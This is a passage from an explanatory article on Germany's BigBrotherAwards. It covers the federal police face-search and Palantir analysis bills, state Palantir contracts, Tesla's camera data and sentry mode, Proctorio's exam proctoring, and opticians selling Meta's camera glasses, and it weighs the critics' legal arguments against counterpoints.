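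Faeser's successor, Alexander Dobrindt of the conservative CSU, revived both plans and received an award for them in 2025. (He received a second award in 2026 for using the tax number as a general identifier.) The 2025 award speech, *Federal Minister of the Interior Alexander Dobrindt* (Niekrenz, 2025), focused on companies such as Clearview AI and PimEyes, which collect photographs from the internet and calculate a biometric template (a set of measurements) for each face. A user uploads a picture of a stranger and receives other pictures of the same person, perhaps from a party or a demonstration.

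Niekrenz called these services illegal because they process the biometric data of everyone they find, without consent. French and Italian authorities had each fined Clearview €20 million. She objected that the police would be relying on lawbreakers and could search for witnesses as well as suspects.

The BKA later confirmed that it was interested in such services. At a parliamentary hearing in September 2026, its vice-president, Martina Link, said that outside providers such as PimEyes would spare the police from collecting and storing the images themselves, which the EU's AI Act forbids. Köver (2026), in *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig*, pointed out that the providers break the same rule. An expert opinion for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch and the Bundestag's research service both concluded that face search is impossible without such a database. Unless somebody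 finds another method, the police could use the power the government is asking for only if someone else broke EU law.

Niekrenz was less careful about Palantir. She said that the Constitutional Court had banned the use of witnesses' data "under any circumstances", but the court criticised Hesse for including uninvolved people without distinction and treated this as a reason for a higher threshold. She also compared Gotham to *Minority Report*, a film in which the police arrest people for murders they have not yet committed. Linking records is different from predicting crimes, and the French and Dutch systems she cited as a warning calculated the risk of welfare fraud. Her comparison is fair only if the police use the software to rate people. She objected more practically that the draft covered betting fraud and receiving stolen goods, which are hard to reconcile with the court's insistence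 on particularly important interests.

### The federal bills in 2026

The government presented its new package of three bills in April 2026. Two concern the powers of the BKA and the Federal Police, and one of these covers powers specifically against international terrorism. The third, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung der Strafprozessordnung*, would add face search and data analysis across investigations to the Code of Criminal Procedure.

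The government seems to have learned from Faeser's defeat. It put the police powers that don't need the Bundesrat's consent into a separate bill, according to the Bundestag paper, so the states can no longer block the whole package.

In a defence quoted by junge Welt, Dobrindt says the BKA and Federal Police could search large amounts of data, recognise patterns and make "hidden connections" visible. The government also cites the growing volume of data in investigations and the threat of terrorism. Alexander Poitz of the police union GdP told the hearing that the bills protect private communications and allow access to sensitive data only for a specific reason and under certain conditions.

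Most of the experts outside the police wanted changes, and some wanted the Bundestag to drop the new powers. Markus Löffelmann, a professor at a federal college for public administration, said data analysis was probably the most powerful instrument lawmakers had had to decide on in 25 years, and that they still had basic work to do. Brüning (2026), in *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall*, criticised the criminal procedure bill for its low thresholds and for letting investigators search without a judge's permission. A judge could at least ask beforehand why a search is necessary. The woman in the earlier example could hardly object herself, because she wouldn't know about the search.

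*Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters* (Rohrbach, 2026) found that the bills do not adequately address discrimination or human control. Police records reflect where officers patrol and whom they stop, so people in heavily policed districts are likely to appear in more of them. Software that looks for connections will find more connections to these people, even if they commit no more crimes than others.

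*Mehr als 167.000 Unterschriften gegen das Überwachungspaket* (Baack, 2026) reports that opponents had collected more than 167,000 signatures by the first reading in July. The three bills were still in committee at the hearing on 21 September. Four days later the Bundestag passed a separate reform of the Federal Police Act, according to ntv's *Bundespolizei bekommt neue Befugnisse* (2026).

### Which states still use Palantir?

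Four of Germany's 16 states use Palantir's software, and three of them are planning or considering a change. North Rhine-Westphalia announced in November 2026 that it would switch to Celonis, a Munich company, when its contract ends in October 2027. Baden-Württemberg has a €25 million contract until 2030 and wants to find a European alternative by then, according to *One of four German states ends Palantir contract* (Monroy, 2026).

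Hesse was the first to buy the software but may give it up. Its licence is due to expire in 2027, and Beuth's successor, Roman Poseck, has said he is ready to leave Palantir, Rath (2026) reported in September in *Der „Einstieg in den Ausstieg“ von Palantir*. For now, Bavaria wants to extend its own contract, even though it hopes to depend less on US suppliers, according to ntv's *Bayern will Polizeisoftware-Vertrag mit Palantir verlängern* (2026).

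A European supplier would largely remove Gössner's concern about access from the United States. Kelber (2026), in *Gläserne Bürger:innen, abhängiger Staat*, would also require open systems that independent experts can check. But a new supplier doesn't change which records the police combine or whom they can search for. Tom Jennissen of the civil rights group Digitale Gesellschaft made this point about North Rhine-Westphalia, where the Celonis software will do the same job for up to seven years.

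## Why did Tesla and other camera systems receive the award?

Tesla received the 2020 mobility award for selling cars that film the people in and around them and send data to the company. The juror Thilo Weichert called the cars illegal. The Dutch data protection authority later also objected to the filming of passers-by, but held the cars' owners responsible for the images. Other awards went to Proctorio, whose software monitors students through their webcams during exams, and to two chains of opticians that sell Meta's camera glasses.

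### What a Tesla recorded in 2020

In his award speech (BigBrotherAwards, 2020), Weichert described eight outside cameras that covered everything around the car up to 250 metres away, along with twelve ultrasonic sensors. The car needed this equipment for driver assistance and its "Autopilot", but the cameras also served as a dashcam. The driver could save the last ten minutes of footage at the push of a button.

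Models 3 and Y also had a camera above the rear-view mirror that pointed at the people inside. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said it was meant for a future in which the cars would work as driverless taxis and owners could find out which passenger had damaged or dirtied the seats.

Sentry mode, which Tesla introduced in 2019, used the car's cameras to watch the surroundings continuously while it was parked. The car started recording if someone walked close by or another car passed. If someone shook the car or broke in, it sent an alarm to the owner's phone and could turn the stereo up to full volume. Owners had put many of the clips on YouTube.

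To show what else was possible, Weichert cited the security researcher Truman Kain, who had connected a minicomputer to a Tesla's USB port. It read number plates, recognised faces and warned the driver if the same car kept appearing behind. With such a device, an owner could use the car to identify strangers, who would have no way of knowing. Kain built it himself, so it is little evidence of Tesla's own intentions.

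### Which data left the car

Owners could copy the dashcam's pictures through the USB port. Tesla's terms also allowed the company to collect "short video clips" from the outside cameras, as well as navigation data, charging information and technical logs. Weichert said it was unclear which sensor data reached Tesla and which the car overwrote.

He gave more detail in an article for the 2020 *Mobilität* issue of DANA, the journal of the German Association for Data Protection, on whose board he sits. An analysis of a Tesla's data traffic had found that the car sent data to servers on the American west coast, sometimes for hours. The data were encrypted, so nobody outside Tesla could tell what they contained.

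In September 2018, a speed camera in Berlin caught a Tesla doing 197 km/h where the limit was 80. According to a press report that Weichert cited, a court ordered Tesla to hand over its data, which showed that the car had reported its position and speed every second. The police could reconstruct the whole journey and found that the driver had reached 209 km/h. Tesla could presumably track someone's trip to a clinic in the same way.

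Tesla said it largely anonymised its data. Weichert replied that Tesla stored the data with the vehicle identification number, which can be used to trace the data to a particular car and usually to its owner. Someone who sold a Tesla could delete the data in the car but not Tesla's copies. He acknowledged that Tesla seemed very reluctant to share data with other companies, although he thought it wanted to keep the data's value for itself.

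In April 2023 Reuters reported that, according to former employees, Tesla staff had shared customers' video clips in internal chats between 2019 and 2022, including one of a naked man approaching a car and one of a Tesla hitting a child on a bicycle. Tesla had promised customers that camera recordings would remain anonymous, but several of the former employees said their software could show where a recording was made. Tesla did not answer Reuters' questions. The report relies on former employees, but several of them gave consistent accounts. It makes Weichert's concern about the clips look justified, although he had not predicted this kind of abuse.

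### Weichert's legal argument

Weichert first objected that Tesla didn't explain why it needed each kind of data. Its terms listed nearly every legal ground in the GDPR, from consent to legitimate interest, without specifying which one applied to which use of the data, so customers couldn't check whether a particular use was lawful. The terms had no date, never mentioned the GDPR, and allowed Tesla to change them on its own.

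The organisers' statement that Tesla can use the data "for any purpose" relies on a rule of German consumer law under which courts read a company's standard terms in the way that is worst for the customer. This is a sensible way to decide whether the terms are valid, but it is not evidence of what Tesla did with the data.

Consent was the weakest of Tesla's legal grounds. Tesla treated use of the car as agreement to the transfer of customers' data. Customers could object, but Tesla warned that the car might then suffer "reduced functionality, serious damage, or inoperability". Weichert commented, "Hurray for voluntariness!" Tesla also asked only the owner, although a colleague or teenage son might be driving.

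Tesla's terms relied on the Privacy Shield for data transfers to the United States, which was a clear error because the European Court of Justice had declared that agreement invalid two months before the gala. The error matters less today, because the EU approved a successor agreement in 2023 for American companies that sign up to it.

China dealt with the same problem more bluntly. In March 2021 it restricted the use of Teslas by soldiers and staff of important state companies, as the BigBrotherAwards noted in an update. Musk denied that the cars were spying. Within months, Tesla announced that it would store its Chinese customers' data in China, so it could evidently keep data in a particular region if a government insisted.

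Weichert's most important objection was to the filming of people who merely walk past a car. He compared it to data retention, the blanket storage of everyone's phone records in case the police need them later. The passers-by have done nothing suspicious, nobody informs them, and they can't tell whether the car is recording. They also can't ask the owner to turn the cameras off, as a guest could ask a host to unplug Alexa, because they don't know whose car it is.

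### Were the cars really illegal?

Weichert concluded that Teslas were "legally inadmissable, plain and simple". But in the next sentence he said that buyers would have to deactivate many services to comply with the GDPR, which implies that they could drive the car lawfully. He did not object to driver assistance, partly automated driving or the AI they require, as long as the data largely stayed in the car and left it only in defined situations, such as when an airbag goes off.

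This demand is practical. Judith Klink-Straub and Tobias Straub explained in the same issue of DANA that an event data recorder continuously stores speed, braking and other values, but overwrites them after a few seconds unless something indicates an accident. The EU has since made such recorders compulsory in new cars.

Leopold Beer, another contributor to the issue, was more lenient towards manufacturers. He thought that their legitimate interest would clearly prevail where a self-driving car needs data to work safely. It is impossible to ask everyone on the road for consent, so the car should immediately delete or anonymise pictures of its surroundings unless another legal ground covers them. This seems right for a moving car, which has to detect pedestrians to brake for them. It does little to justify sentry mode, since a parked car doesn't need pictures of everyone who passes.

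The Federal Court of Justice had already ruled in 2018 that permanent dashcam recording without a specific reason broke data protection law, although courts could still use the footage to establish who caused an accident. The court noted that a camera could overwrite its pictures at short intervals and save them only after a collision. Sentry mode in 2020 was more limited than permanent recording because it needed a trigger, but a person walking past could set it off, which is a very weak reason to film someone.

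### Who is responsible, the driver or the maker?

In an email on 18 September 2020, the day of the gala, Tesla said that its data processing had the legal basis the GDPR requires. It also said that the customer alone was responsible for dashcam images unless local law provided otherwise.

The GDPR places most duties on the "controller", meaning whoever decides why and how to process personal data. An owner who switches on sentry mode in a public street makes that decision. The exception for purely private activities doesn't help the owner, because the European Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that it doesn't cover a home camera that also films the street.

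Weichert argued that Tesla was jointly responsible, relying on three judgments of the same court. One held that the operator of a Facebook page shares responsibility with Facebook. Another held that the Jehovah's Witnesses community was jointly responsible for notes its members took on doorstep visits, even if it never saw them, because it organised the preaching. On this reasoning, Tesla couldn't avoid responsibility merely by leaving the pictures in the car. However, the community had its own purpose in the visits, and it is less clear that Tesla has one when an owner guards a parked car. The GDPR only encourages manufacturers to design products that protect privacy, unless they process the data themselves.

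The Dutch data protection authority, which is responsible for Tesla's European headquarters in Amsterdam, ended its inquiry into sentry mode in February 2023. It found that many parked Teslas had filmed everyone who came near and that a car parked in front of a window could film inside someone's home. But it considered the car's owner legally responsible for the images and did not fine Tesla.

Tesla had changed the function during the inquiry. The car now reacted when someone touched it rather than at every suspicious movement. By default it only alerted the owner's phone, and owners had to switch filming on. The headlights then warned passers-by, and the car kept no more than ten minutes of footage.

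The outcome supports Weichert's criticism of sentry mode but not his verdict on the whole car, since a software update removed much of the problem. It also shows a weakness in the law. The authority held owners responsible, but they could only switch the function off, while Tesla could protect passers-by in thousands of streets with one update. The authority therefore depended on Tesla's cooperation to get the result it wanted.

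Weichert had called on German authorities to act too, but they had already hinted that they felt overwhelmed by a company like Tesla. In October 2020 the organisers complained in the headline of an update that Tesla was benefiting from underfunded authorities. Weichert also suggested that consumer associations could sue, and in July 2022 their national federation, the vzbv, did so in Berlin. It accused Tesla of not telling customers that they risked a fine and could hardly use sentry mode lawfully in public, because they would need the consent of passers-by. The suit concerned what Tesla told its customers, so it could not settle whether the cameras themselves were legal.

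Tesla still sells its cars in Germany in 2026, but that doesn't mean the cars comply with the GDPR. Weichert pointed out that data protection played no part in the approval of new car models.

### Proctorio and the wandering eyes

When universities closed in the pandemic, many moved their exams online. Proctorio offered software to supervise these exams automatically. Students had to install it and leave their webcam on throughout. Examiners could also require a "room scan", in which students showed the camera their whole room. The software compared students' behaviour with stored patterns and flagged anything unusual, such as repeated glances in one direction, so that examiners could watch the recording.

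Wedde (2021), in *Proctorio GmbH*, said that in 25 years of university teaching he had never found it suspicious when students let their eyes wander while thinking, as long as they didn't look at a neighbour's paper. A human supervisor can usually tell the difference and can calm a nervous student with a few words. American students had told the *Washington Post* that the software also flagged them for scrolling too often or finishing too quickly. Noise and bad lighting could make someone look suspicious too, which puts students in crowded flats at a disadvantage. Wedde also doubted that anyone can freely consent to surveillance in a compulsory exam.

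He exaggerated when he said that the software effectively suspended the presumption of innocence, because the examiner could still reject a false alarm. But a student who knows that any glance might trigger a false alarm will probably find the exam more stressful.

Proctorio advertised its product as GDPR-compliant. It told students that they could look away to think and had nothing to worry about if they used no aids. This is only reassuring if the software can recognise cheating. In a 2021 experiment at the University of Twente, Laura Bergmans and colleagues asked six of 30 students to cheat, and Proctorio flagged none of them. The group was small, and its members studied computer science, so they may have been unusually good at deceiving software. The experiment also provides little evidence of how often the software flags honest students. Still, a university that puts all its students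 under surveillance should have better evidence that the software detects cheating.

The EU's AI Act allows such software but classifies AI that monitors students for cheating as high-risk, so its providers must meet requirements for accuracy and human oversight.

### The opticians and Meta's glasses

Fielmann and Apollo received the 2026 technology award for selling Meta's Ray-Ban glasses, which have a camera and microphones in the frame. Bergt (2026) reported in *Big Brother Award wegen Smart Glasses* that Niekrenz called the glasses "disguised stalkerware". Stalkerware normally means software that people secretly install on a partner's phone. The comparison is harsh on customers who want the glasses for phone calls or translation, but it fits when someone uses them to film people secretly.

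Men have filmed women in gyms and swimming pools, or while asking them for their phone numbers, and then posted the videos, according to *Fielmann und Apollo Optik erhalten „Überwachungs-Oscar“* (Scheibchen, 2026). Workers for a contractor in Kenya reportedly had to prepare AI training recordings that showed naked people and people using the toilet. Some of the wearers may not have known that they were recording or that a stranger would watch.

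A small white light on the frame is supposed to warn people that they are being filmed. Alexandra Geese (2026), a Green member of the European Parliament, objects that the light is easy to tamper with and easy to overlook in some lighting conditions. Even if everyone noticed it, anyone who objected to being filmed would still have to confront a stranger.

Niekrenz blamed the opticians for bringing the glasses to people beyond technology enthusiasts. She said that people could now try them on in every German pedestrian zone, which made the two chains "complicit". "Every" is an exaggeration in Fielmann's case. Its chief executive, Marc Fielmann, said in August 2026 that it sold smart glasses in about 200 of its roughly 1,300 branches worldwide, according to medianet's *Fielmann dämpft Erwartungen an Smartglasses* (2026). He added that the company would offer them everywhere if demand were terrific,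 so he apparently limited sales for commercial reasons.

It would be difficult to hold a shop responsible under the GDPR, because an optician doesn't decide whom a customer films. The campaign group HateAid therefore relies on the TDDDG, a German law on privacy in digital services. In August 2026 it filed a criminal complaint against the managers of Meta's Irish subsidiary, Ray-Ban and Oakley, and of Fielmann, Apollo and two other retailers. HateAid's *Big Brother is watching* (2026) argues that selling the glasses violates this law and that everyone involved in the sale must be held responsible.

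The TDDDG prohibits the sale of devices that look like everyday objects and are particularly suited to, and intended for, secret recording. In 2017 the Federal Network Agency used an earlier version of this rule against Cayla, a talking doll with a hidden microphone. The glasses look like an everyday object, but it is less clear that they are intended for secret recording, since Meta can point to the light and to their many other uses. If prosecutors decide that they are, retailers could also be liable, because the law covers sellers as well as manufacturers.

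Apollo also has a weaker case than Fielmann for calling itself just a retailer, because it belongs to EssilorLuxottica, which makes the glasses with Meta.

The vzbv took narrower action in November 2026, when it sued the Ray-Ban company Luxottica and began proceedings against Meta over advertising, data protection and the recording light, according to Retail-News' *Smart Glasses* (2026). Nearly 200,000 people have signed a petition to ban camera glasses that allow secret recording. The Bundestag's digital committee discussed such devices on the day the organisers handed over the signatures, but Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Fast 200.000 Unterschriften gegen Spanner-Brillen* (2026) reported no concrete political consequences.
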